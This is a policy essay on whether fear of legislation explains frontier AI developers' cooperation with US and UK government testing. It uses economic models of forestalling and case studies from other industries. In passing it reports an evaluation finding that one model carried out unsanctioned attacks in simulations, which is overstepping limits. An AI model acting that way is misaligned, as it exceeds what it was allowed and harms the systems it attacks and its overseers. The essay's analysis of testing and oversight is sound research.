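# Do AI developers believe legislatures will act? The threat of law behind voluntary and access-only government testing of frontier AI

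## Voluntary and access-only testing, and how a law could replace them

Government researchers test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some developers give outside testers pre-deployment access, which means the testers can examine a model before the public can use it. No national law in the United States or Britain requires developers to do this.

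Most large AI developers let the government test their models, though no law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By late June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, as Stanciuc reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

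Developers' cooperation is a little puzzling, because a test takes up engineers' time, exposes an unreleased product to outsiders and may turn up something embarrassing just before a launch. One explanation is that developers expect a legislature to impose something stricter if they don't cooperate. Another is that government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company may not, and their advice can improve a product. The first explanation works only if developers have believed that legislatures would act.

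### The American and British testers

The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It became CAISI in June 2025 and had been renamed again by November 2026, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

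Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the government, and its government page lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its access rests on partnerships and memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent. It lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the companies it works with in this way. The trade association techUK (2024) stressed that the institute is not a regulator.

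Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than its US counterpart, CAISI. The institute's *About* page lists £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one. At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, so the Associated Press figure looks closer.

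### What happens in a test

Developers may hand over a model shortly before its launch, so testers at Britain's AI Security Institute design their experiments, and even draft the report, in advance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published before it took its current name, describes this routine. Only people on a named list may work on a given test, and each company and each exercise gets a code name. Participation can be wider in the United States, where NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

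The British testers ask for both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. They also want to be able to switch off the safeguards around the model and to fine-tune it, meaning to train it a little further on their own examples. They ask for this because testers learn very little about a model's ability from a refusal. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Developers also frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI.

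Testers then run experiments. The easiest to run are sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry, with another AI model grading the answers against a marking scheme written by human experts. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and a goal. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The most laborious experiments are human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

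Because testing takes time, the AI Security Institute sorted its tests into three tiers. A light, automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, a standard round with more manual work takes another one to two weeks. A full investigation, with extensive red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can last several weeks. The staff called these tiers an ideal that they were still working towards. A developer can therefore weaken a test by delivering the model five days before launch, or by handing over only the version with its safeguards on, and still say truthfully that the government tested its model.

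The developer gets the results first, ideally before release, so that it can fix the problems the testers found. The two countries differ in what happens next. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential and publishes selected findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI published its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Published findings can be unfavorable to the developer. In September 2026 UK AISI published a result showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

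CAISI has gone quiet by comparison. In a June 2026 letter, the office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and by November ABC News described the halt as a fact. Judging by NIST's list, the centre's recent public assessments are mostly of Chinese models. One is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with UK AISI. If CAISI warned an American developer about a model this autumn, the public probably does not know.

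### Voluntary, access-only and blocking

Voluntary testing is government testing that a developer may refuse or end without breaking any law. CAISI and UK AISI both test on these terms, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 left them in place. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer can refuse a request, such as one for fine-tuning access, or offer less than was asked. It can also dispute a finding, or ignore it and release the model on schedule.

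Under access-only testing, the law requires the developer to give testers access, but the testers cannot delay or block the release, even if they report alarming results. A developer that refuses access faces a fine or a court order, though it can argue in court that a particular request goes too far.

American states have come close to this, but with private evaluators instead of government ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the bill Illinois lawmakers approved in 2026 requires outside evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills before passage or signature. Outside testing therefore remains voluntary in those two states, and developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

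Testing with power to block attaches a legal consequence to the result. An authority may have to approve a model before anyone can sell it, as with new medicines, or may be able to order it off the market later. A developer that dislikes a finding then has to fix the model, appeal, or stay out of that market. The European Union's AI Act has some of these features. It doesn't require approval before release, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

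The testers' own views support an argument against giving an authority the power to block models. Staff at the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for a test to certify that a system is safe, and techUK likewise described the institute's evaluations as early warnings. An authority that had to approve or block models on such evidence would sometimes block a harmless one and sometimes approve a dangerous one. This is a reason to be cautious about the law, but a much weaker reason for a developer to ignore a specific warning about one of its models.

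A legislative threat is a signal, open or implied, that a legislature will pass binding rules unless companies change their conduct. Under voluntary testing, the threat deters refusal only if a developer believes that turning the testers away would make a mandatory law noticeably more likely and that living under that law would be worse than accepting the test. The same is true of less open refusals, such as late delivery.

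Under access-only testing the law already deals with refusal, so the threat of further law has to deter developers from ignoring what the testers find, which looks harder. Legislators can easily notice that Meta has not signed an agreement, but they will have more trouble noticing that a company received a list of nine weaknesses, repaired four and called the matter closed, especially if nobody publishes the list. The threatened law is also a bigger step, because it would have to give somebody the power to stop a product.

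### How a bill becomes law

A developer judging how seriously to take a threat of legislation has to estimate whether a bill can pass, and the rules for passing one differ a good deal between jurisdictions.

The US House of Representatives and Senate must pass the same text, each by a simple majority. For most bills, however, it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and allow that vote. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010, so in practice a testing law needs support from both. A special procedure for budget bills avoids the 60-vote requirement, but its rules leave little room for regulation. Once both chambers pass a bill, the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain a veto if all 100 vote. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and the present Congress ends in early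 January 2027.

A bill must clear all of these hurdles, so the probabilities of clearing each one multiply. Suppose a developer thinks a bill has a 50% chance of passing the House, a 30% chance of passing the Senate if the House passes it, and a 50% chance of being signed by the president after that. Ignoring veto overrides, its chance of becoming law is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a bill with plenty of support can still be unlikely to succeed.

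California also has two chambers, but no 60% hurdle. Most bills need 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the state Senate. The main obstacle is the governor, whose veto is in effect final because the legislature has not used its power to override one, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, for more than four decades. Congress can also preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them on the same matter. A developer facing a strict California bill can therefore hope for a veto or, failing that, preemption.

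In the European Union, the Commission proposes a regulation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, must agree on the text. The Council normally needs the votes of 55% of the member states, which is 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No president can veto the result. A regulation applies in every member state without further national laws, though its duties often start in stages over several years. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can fine companies, which can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Once such a law is passed, developers have to guess whether the Commission will use its powers, and whether Parliament and the Council will soften or postpone the rules before it does.

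### Pressure that does not come from a legislature

Developers have other reasons to allow testing, which are easily mistaken for fear of a new law. One is that the executive branch can act under existing laws. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. Two months later, in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office, the signers were still asking which legal authorities the administration meant to use for such restrictions. A company that agrees to testing after such an episode may be thinking about the White House and hardly at all about Congress.

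The executive can also apply pressure while ruling out legislation, or at least showing no interest in it. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, promised that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 six companies signed a White House pact on audits and internal controls, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described as a continuation of self-regulation. The executive can still affect the threat of legislation, because a president who promises to sign or veto a bill changes its chances of becoming law.

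Courts, customers and the press can also give developers reasons to accept testing, even if legislatures do nothing. People harmed by a model can sue under ordinary liability law, so a developer may want a record of outside testing for its defence. A customer such as a bank may ask for test results before it buys. Journalists can make a developer look bad if it is the only one that hasn't agreed to testing, as happened to Meta in June.

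Timing can help separate the causes. If developers widen access as a bill advances and narrow it when the bill fails, the bill was probably part of the reason. But timing can mislead, because a bill may coincide with other causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements became public in August 2024, in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill. When NIST announced the agreements, it said the testing would build on President Biden's executive order and on promises developers had already made to the White House.

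## How the threat of a law can change what a company does

A legislature can influence companies by threatening to pass a law, even if it never passes it. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) draws on ten case studies to explain how. A legislative threat combines a warning with a promise, often unspoken, to drop the law if companies do what the legislature wants. The threat would not work without the promise, because a company that expects the law to pass anyway gains nothing by complying.

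Halfteck distinguishes explicit, implicit and anticipatory legislative threats. A senator who tells AI developers to accept testing or face a mandate makes an explicit threat. If the senator only calls a hearing and introduces a bill, the threat is implicit. A threat is anticipatory when the company acts on its own guess about what lawmakers will soon want, without any legislator having said anything. Outsiders have trouble detecting an anticipatory threat because the only sign of it may be the conduct they are trying to explain.

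Some threats are bluffs, so Halfteck also considers what makes a threat credible. Legislators may commit themselves in advance, for example by promising voters a law, so that backing down would embarrass them. They may have a reputation for carrying out threats. They may also be angry enough to push a bill through even when dropping it would serve them better. In *Ruling by bullying*, which is about official pressure on internet companies, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) adds that formal steps such as hearings and requests for information suggest a stronger commitment. But officials also apply pressure in private conversations, which researchers rarely see, so a count of bills and hearings will miss some threats.

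Halfteck thinks legislative threats work well because companies know their own business better than lawmakers do and can adapt their conduct faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a legislator can also use a threat to get a policy that lacks majority support, and there is no statute for the president to veto or courts to review. Halfteck concludes that the long-run damage to democracy outweighs the gains, and recommends laws with a delayed start and an expiry date instead.

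A threat to pass a law that lacks majority support works only if companies overestimate how many legislators would vote for it. Large AI developers can afford lobbyists who track votes, so a threat from a single senator probably worries them less than it would worry a small firm.

### Shadows and pyramids

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for self-regulation that companies keep up because the state might otherwise step in. Scharpf (1993) laid the groundwork in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, arguing that negotiations in general achieve more inside an existing structure such as a hierarchical organisation. For instance, two departments of a ministry have good reason to find a compromise if the minister can impose one.

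Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, argued that public and private bodies almost always negotiate under the threat of state intervention, because the state sets the rules and can correct or replace the result. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of the threat hard to test. If the threat is nearly always present, only a change in its strength could explain why a company opens its models to testers in one year and not in another.

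Héritier and Lehmkuhl argue in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* that a company's response depends on how likely legislators are to carry out a threat and how they would do it. They also hypothesize that governments have less control over the bodies they rely on when the technology is complex, or when several authorities with different wishes supervise the same body. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well, since the technology is complex and a developer may be dealing with authorities in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels at the same time.

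The threat may also weaken once companies have begun to regulate themselves. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found that the threat of legislation prompted European industries to regulate themselves, but that control over them was weak once they had avoided the law. If AI testing follows this pattern, a threat could lead a developer to sign an agreement but do little to make it comply well. A credible threat can also fail from the start, as Meyer found in European freight transport.

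Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, published in 1992, is about how a regulator chooses "when to punish, when to persuade", as Álvarez Ugarte quotes them. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade a company. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a fine, and at the top takes away the company's licence. Most cases stay at the base because companies know that the regulator can escalate. Without a credible threat of the harshest penalties, a company can safely ignore persuasion. The middle steps matter too, since few companies would believe that a regulator would shut them down over a late document.

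CAISI has only the base of such a pyramid. It cannot fine a developer that delivers a model late unless Congress first passes a statute, which would be out of proportion to a missed delivery date. The threat of a law is therefore least believable for small evasions, even those that can spoil a test.

### When cooperation is worth its cost

Economists have modelled these ideas, mostly for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation. Both sides can gain from a deal, because a company that chooses its own methods may meet a goal more cheaply than under a statute, and the government saves on administration. The terms a company will accept depend on what it expects to happen without a deal. If it thinks a law has a 40% chance of passing and would cost it $10 million,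 it should accept any deal that removes the threat and costs less than $4 million.

A similar sum works for AI testing. The formula below is only an illustration and does not come from any of these authors. A developer cooperates if:

cost of cooperating < (chance of a law if it refuses − chance if it cooperates) × extra cost of that law

If a developer refuses to cooperate, its expected loss is the chance that a law follows multiplied by the loss the law would cause. If it cooperates, it takes on the burden of cooperating and still faces some chance of the law. Cooperating leaves the developer better off when that burden is smaller than the expected loss it avoids by making the law less likely. Voluntary action that lowers the chance of a law in this way is called forestalling.

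Suppose a law would cost a developer $500 million, and that its chance of passing is 12% if the developer refuses testing and 10% if it cooperates. Cooperating lowers the chance by two percentage points, which is worth $10 million (2% of $500 million). If the chances were 60% and 58%, cooperating would still be worth $10 million. The law would be about five times as likely to pass, but the developer would have no more reason to cooperate, because the value of cooperating depends on the difference between the two chances. A disaster that raised both chances by the same number of percentage points would therefore leave that value unchanged.

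These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a modest threat can persuade a developer to accept some testing requests but not others. If a round of testing takes $3 million of engineers' time, the developer should agree to it. If the testers then ask for another week, and a week's delay costs $20 million in sales, it should refuse, even though the threat is the same.

We can't tell much about whether a developer will cooperate with government testing just from how likely it thinks a law is. A company that puts the likelihood at 90% may refuse every request because it thinks nothing it does will change the outcome. Another may put it at 10% and cooperate eagerly because it thinks refusing would double the chance of a law.

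Companies also choose how much to do, and critics who expect to win a law will not settle for a small concession. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models this choice for a polluting industry. An environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign for a law, and the industry can clean up in advance, just enough that the campaign is no longer worth its cost to the group. In the model, the cost of cleaning up rises with the square of the amount, so doing half as much costs a quarter as much. The table applies the paper's equations to a campaign that costs the group a tenth of what the law would be worth to it.

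| Chance the law passes if the group campaigns | Clean-up that prevents a campaign (share of what the law would require) | Cost of that clean-up (share of the law's cost) | Expected cost of doing nothing (share of the law's cost) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0% | 0%, as the group stays out | Do nothing |
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | Clean up |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Do nothing |
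| 80% | 88% | 77% | 80% | Clean up |

A higher chance of a law can either increase or reduce what an industry does voluntarily. When the chance rises from 15% to 50%, the industry stops cleaning up. The group seeking the law now has a good chance of getting it, so only a very large concession would persuade it not to try, and the industry prefers to risk the law passing. At 80%, that risk is too high, and the industry concedes nearly everything the law would have required.

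In the same model, an industry that doesn't know how determined its opponents are will sometimes do enough to satisfy the most determined of them. A developer might open its AI models to testers for this reason even when no bill is close to a vote.

### Delay, free-riding and other complications

Laws often take effect years after they pass, and companies care less about distant costs. If the $500 million is due in three years and the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, it is equivalent to about $376 million today. The two-percentage-point difference is then worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million. If the developer also sees a one-in-three chance that lawmakers will repeal the law before it takes effect, the value drops to $5 million. A start-up that needs to raise money soon may discount future costs at a much higher rate.

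Several companies usually face the same threat, and each would prefer to leave cooperation to the others. For example, six developers might each face the $500 million law, and each one that cooperates might lower the chance of the law by two percentage points, at a cost to itself of $15 million. If all six cooperate, the chance falls by 12 points and each developer's expected loss falls by $60 million, well above the $15 million it spends. But each developer's own cooperation reduces its expected loss by only $10 million, so it does better by refusing, whatever the others do. This free-riding can leave all six with a law that they could have prevented.

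Free-riding does not always ruin voluntary schemes. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds that when an industry must meet a joint target or pay a tax on its emissions, some firms still have an incentive to take part. Suppose lawmakers will lower the chance of the law by the full 12 points if at least four of the six developers sign up, and will do nothing if fewer do. Once three have signed, signing costs the fourth $15 million and saves it $60 million. If any of the four then left, the threat would return, while the other two developers benefit without paying.

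In June 2026, Meta was the only holdout. It could free-ride on the other companies' participation if broad participation was enough to satisfy lawmakers. But if a single holdout could prompt lawmakers to act, Meta's signature would do more to prevent a law than any other company's.

Lyon and Maxwell note that a company may welcome regulation that raises its rivals' costs. For example, a developer that already tests its models thoroughly might spend $100 million complying with a testing law but gain $150 million in business from less careful competitors. It would come out $50 million ahead, so forestalling the law would be a mistake. The developer might still cooperate with government testers, perhaps to show lawmakers that mandatory testing is practical. To outsiders, its cooperation would look the same as that of a competitor that fears the law.

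Cooperation can also supply the evidence for a stricter law. Suppose again that refusal leaves the chance of a law at 12%, and that cooperation lowers it to 10% if the tests find nothing alarming but raises it to 30% if they do. A developer that sees a 10% risk of an alarming result should expect a 12% chance of a law after cooperating (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%), the same as if it had refused. A developer that sees a 50% risk should expect a 20% chance of a law, and would do much better to refuse. The threat is therefore least effective on the developers whose models most need testing. Keeping the results confidential reduces this problem for developers, which gives them a reason to bargain over publication as well as access.

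The discussion so far has assumed that the chance of a law depends only on whether developers cooperate, but they can also lobby against it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a model of pollution policy, the chance of a law depends on a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. Companies still make voluntary agreements in this model, and the agreements serve society better than the threatened law would. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, however, could not rule out agreements that raise companies' costs and leave society worse off. For an AI developer, lobbying is an alternative to testing. If $5 million of lobbying lowers the chance of a law as much as $10 million of cooperation, the developer should lobby first.

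### The sum when the law already requires access

Under access-only testing, the choice left to the developer is whether to act on what the testers find. It will do so if:

cost of acting on the findings < (chance of a stricter law if it ignores them − chance if it acts) × extra cost of the stricter law

Suppose a law with power to block releases would cost the developer $2 billion, and lawmakers who learn that the developer ignored a warning become two percentage points more likely to pass the law. Acting on the warning then saves the developer an expected $40 million. If the repair and a two-week delay together cost $20 million, the developer should make the repair.

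But if the developer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that lawmakers will learn of the warning, acting on it is worth $4 million, and the developer should release the model as it is. The $20 million repair is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is at least even. If the chance stays at one in ten, the threatened law would have to cost $10 billion to make the repair worthwhile. Requiring testers to publish their findings could therefore do more to encourage repairs than threatening a much harsher law. The same calculation applies to voluntary testing once a developer has let the testers in.

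### Telling other motives from fear of a law

A developer's other reasons to cooperate lower the net cost of cooperating. If a test costs $15 million in staff time and delay but brings advice worth $8 million, the net cost is $7 million, and a threat worth $10 million is enough to make the developer cooperate. If the advice is worth $20 million, the developer would cooperate with no threat at all, so a bill before Congress at the time would not be the reason.

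If developers cooperate to get technical help, they are likely to give more access to more skilled testers. If CAISI lost its best biologists, a developer that wants advice would have less reason to send it models for biological testing, but a developer worried about Congress would still want to be seen sending them. A developer that values the advice is also likely to keep cooperating after a bill fails.

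Concern for reputation is harder to separate from fear of a law, because both give a developer reason to make its cooperation known. A company trying to impress customers and the press would likely announce its testing around product launches and be as happy with a respected private tester as with a government one. A company trying to impress legislators would likely brief committee staff and make its offers before hearings and votes. Deep access that a developer never mentions in public is poor evidence that it cares about its public reputation, though it may have told legislators in private.

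If developers cooperate with testing because of government contracts, those with large federal customers should give more access than those without, especially to agencies that buy from them or advise the buyers. A developer that loses its contracts should lose interest in testing. Fear of a law, by contrast, should affect every developer the law would cover, whether or not it sells to the government.

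Fear of the executive branch is the easiest explanation to distinguish from fear of legislation, because a deadlocked legislature can make the executive stronger. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule point out that a president can act alone more freely when gridlock removes any real threat of a legislative override. A deadlock in Congress should therefore make developers less afraid of a new statute and possibly more afraid of the White House. If developers give the government more access while bills are failing and officials are threatening to use existing powers, fear of the executive is the better explanation. Fear of legislation explains the change better if it happens as a bill gains votes and the White House shows no interest.

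A developer often has several of these motives for agreeing to a tester's request, so its agreement reveals little about its reasons. But publishing an embarrassing result or delaying a launch by a week often brings the developer no advice, praise or contract. A developer that agrees to do either anyway probably fears what someone might do if it refuses.

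## What happened when other industries were threatened with laws

Researchers have looked for the effect of legislative threats in industries as different as chemicals and television. They cannot directly observe how likely a company thinks a law is, so they have to use something measurable as a proxy. The reliability of their conclusions depends on how closely that proxy tracks the company's belief.

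### Toxic chemicals in the United States

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) uses membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of law. In its model, as in Lyon and Maxwell's later one, companies can clean up in advance to make campaigning for a law less worthwhile. If citizens organise anyway, they and the companies lobby over how much more cleanup the law will require.

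When companies cut pollution early, citizens have less to gain from campaigning for a law, and companies that have already made the cheap cuts will fight harder against the expensive ones that remain. The model predicts that companies make more voluntary cuts as organising gets easier for citizens, until it is so easy that citizens would campaign for a law regardless. Companies then stop making voluntary cuts.

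The data came from a 1986 federal law that made companies report their releases of more than 300 toxic chemicals. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett followed 17 of these chemicals, state by state, from 1987 to 1992. For each state, they divided the releases by the value of goods shipped by seven industries, including chemicals, oil refining and metals. Then they compared states that had many conservation-group members per person with states that had few.

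A raw comparison could mislead, because people who care about the environment may move to cleaner states. The economists therefore predicted each state's membership from factors such as income, education and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote, and used the prediction instead of the actual number. States with higher predicted membership released less toxic material per dollar of goods, and the link was statistically significant. These states also made larger cuts over the six years.

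In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a programme that asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals voluntarily, with federal regulation as the unspoken alternative. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the reporting list fell by 22%. If the 17 had fallen only as fast as the rest, their 1994 releases would have been about a third higher. But the EPA may have picked chemicals that companies could cut cheaply, and Maxwell and colleagues accepted that the programme's effect was hard to measure.

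Membership of conservation groups is a weak measure of the threat of a new law, because members also organise boycotts, sue polluters and press officials to enforce existing rules. Maxwell and colleagues counted strict enforcement as part of the threat, which is reasonable for their purpose but combines what a legislature might do with what an executive might do. Predicting membership from votes doesn't remove the problem, since a state with fewer Republican voters may inspect its factories more often.

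Activists may turn to companies because they have given up on getting a law passed. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe campaigners who found Congress too slow and went directly to businesses. Such campaigns helped create private certification schemes, which govern 14% of the world's temperate rainforests and 7% of its fisheries. Factories in a state with many conservationists could therefore be cleaner even if no company expected a new law.

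Companies sometimes join voluntary schemes without a serious threat of legislation. In the 1990s the US government set up several climate programmes when regulation of greenhouse gases was a remote prospect. Participants got modest benefits, such as information about other companies' projects.

### Voluntary agreements in Europe

European researchers have studied cases in which the threat of law was more specific. Héritier and Eckert examined environmental agreements in the plastics and paper industries and concluded that control is weak once an industry has avoided a law. The two agreements performed differently, which they attributed to market incentives. Companies needed less monitoring where complying also made commercial sense.

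AI developers have commercial reasons to fix some weaknesses but not others. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its customers' files, so the developer has good reason to fix that flaw even without the threat of a law. But few customers would notice that a model gives too much help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. If the threat of a law fades, developers will probably neglect flaws of this second kind.

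Industry associations cannot easily take over the state's role. Héritier and Eckert (2009), in *Self-Regulation by Associations*, found that associations handled disputes over who should bear the costs fairly well, because they could write flexible contracts or compensate the losers, but handled free-riding badly, because they had no powerful way to punish it. An association of AI developers would have had the same trouble if it had wanted Meta to sign a testing agreement in June 2026.

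Meyer studied intermodal freight transport, in which the same container travels by ship, rail and road. The companies failed to reach a workable arrangement, even though the European Commission's threat was credible and public authorities had a good deal of control over the private negotiations. A threat can make each company want an agreement without helping them agree on its terms.

### Does voluntary action weaken support for a law?

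A company's voluntary action can forestall a law only if it makes people want the law less. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* through experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often ask for environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

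If AI testing works the same way, a single holdout reduces the protection the other developers hoped to get from cooperating. That gives them a reason to press the holdout to join, whereas companies are usually assumed to be happy to let a rival take the blame.

Dana and Nadler found some evidence that voluntary action can instead increase support for a law. They ran two studies on politically divisive practices, such as keeping hens out of cages or managing forests sustainably. People who learn that companies have adopted such a practice might conclude that the problem is under control and a law is unnecessary, or that the problem is real and deserves a law. In the studies, announced changes in corporate practice could raise support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators use companies' endorsements in their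 own public information campaigns.

The two sets of results are compatible, because the experiments dealt with different practices and a voluntary step can both reassure and alarm people. Government testing of AI could well do both. When a developer announces tests for biological weapons, the public learns that somebody is checking, but also that the product might help to make such weapons, a danger some voters will not have heard of before.

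Surveys give some reason to think that alarm affects public support for AI regulation more than reassurance does. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. Neither trust in technology companies nor political ideology had a significant association with support. Respondents also chose between packages of rules with different features, and on average they preferred government authority to private authority. These results give little support to the idea that a developer can make a law less likely by earning the public's trust. They can't settle the matter, because the survey had no question about how people would react to a voluntary testing agreement.

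### Television in the 1970s and social media in 2021

Officials can also get results from a threat they never state. In 1974 congressional committees told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to report on what it would do about violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the three national networks and urged them to keep the early evening suitable for children, but he did not propose a rule. "Here are some thoughts I have," he later testified (quoted in Álvarez Ugarte). The networks quickly agreed, and the "family viewing hour" began in the autumn of 1975.

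The networks had little reason to sue the government, but television writers did, since the policy limited what they could write. The Writers Guild of America, West sued the FCC, and in 1976 a federal judge found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by pressuring the networks. An appeals court set that decision aside in 1979, ruling that the writers should have taken their complaint to the FCC first. The lawsuit still made Wiley's private conversations public.

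This is an impressive example of a threat working, but the threat came only partly from Congress. The networks owned stations that needed FCC licences, so they had to worry about Wiley's agency even without a new law. A suggestion from CAISI's director would carry less weight.

A much later lawsuit exposed the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies over false claims about Covid-19. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 events from 2021 in one of the court's decisions. Nearly three-quarters were private exchanges, made up of 51 emails, 14 meetings and 2 phone calls. In July of that year, a White House official sent Facebook an angry private email demanding answers. Two days later, President Biden said publicly that the platforms were "killing people". Soon afterwards, the Facebook executive Nick Clegg wrote to the surgeon general that he was "keen to find a way to de-escalate and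 work together".

The Supreme Court found this record inadequate to support the case against the government, and critics have accused the trial judge of misrepresenting some of the exchanges. The record is better evidence of how officials and companies talk to each other than of how much effect the pressure had.

Companies can also reverse their policies when the officials change. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the earlier government pressure was wrong and that he regretted not speaking out. In January 2025 he ended Meta's use of fact-checkers in the United States, a change that suited the incoming administration. An AI developer that gave testers access to its models mainly to please one government might withdraw that access under the next.

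Whether a bill passes can also be a poor guide to how much pressure companies face. Congress abandoned two online piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, in 2012, but major internet companies later adopted some of the bills' provisions voluntarily in private deals. A developer that keeps admitting testers after a bill fails may therefore still be responding to the people who wanted the bill.

### How frontier AI compares

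Threats of legislation seem to work best when companies can see a particular law coming, there are few companies, outsiders can check their conduct, and the legislature is capable of passing the law. The evidence for each condition is uneven. For example, the American chemical companies cut pollution without a particular bill in view, and the intermodal transport companies failed to regulate themselves even though they believed the threat.

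Frontier developers have usually faced proposed legislation, so the first condition mostly holds. But the bills have not always threatened to require what the testers want. For instance, a developer could comply with the Illinois bill by hiring a private evaluator, without giving CAISI any more access.

A threat of law is also more likely to work when an industry has few companies. Wiley needed to persuade only three networks. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database for spotting terrorist material, apparently to reduce the chance of European regulation. American frontier AI is almost as concentrated, and officials can meet the heads of its main developers all at once.

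Outsiders can check less of what frontier AI developers do than they could with television networks or chemical companies. Anyone with a television could see whether a network was keeping its promise at eight in the evening, and a law forced chemical companies to report their releases. With AI testing, outsiders can check little more than whether a developer has signed an agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. Nearly all of them got credit for stating which uses of their models were inappropriate, which takes little effort and is easy to check. Only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations. The paper recommended more clearly defined commitments and ways for the public to verify them.

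The last condition, a capable legislature, is most doubtful for Congress, which has more direct power over CAISI than any other legislature. In 2017 Senator Dianne Feinstein told social media companies, whose platforms had been misused in the 2016 election, to "do something about it, or we will". Congress passed no general law on disinformation in the years that followed.

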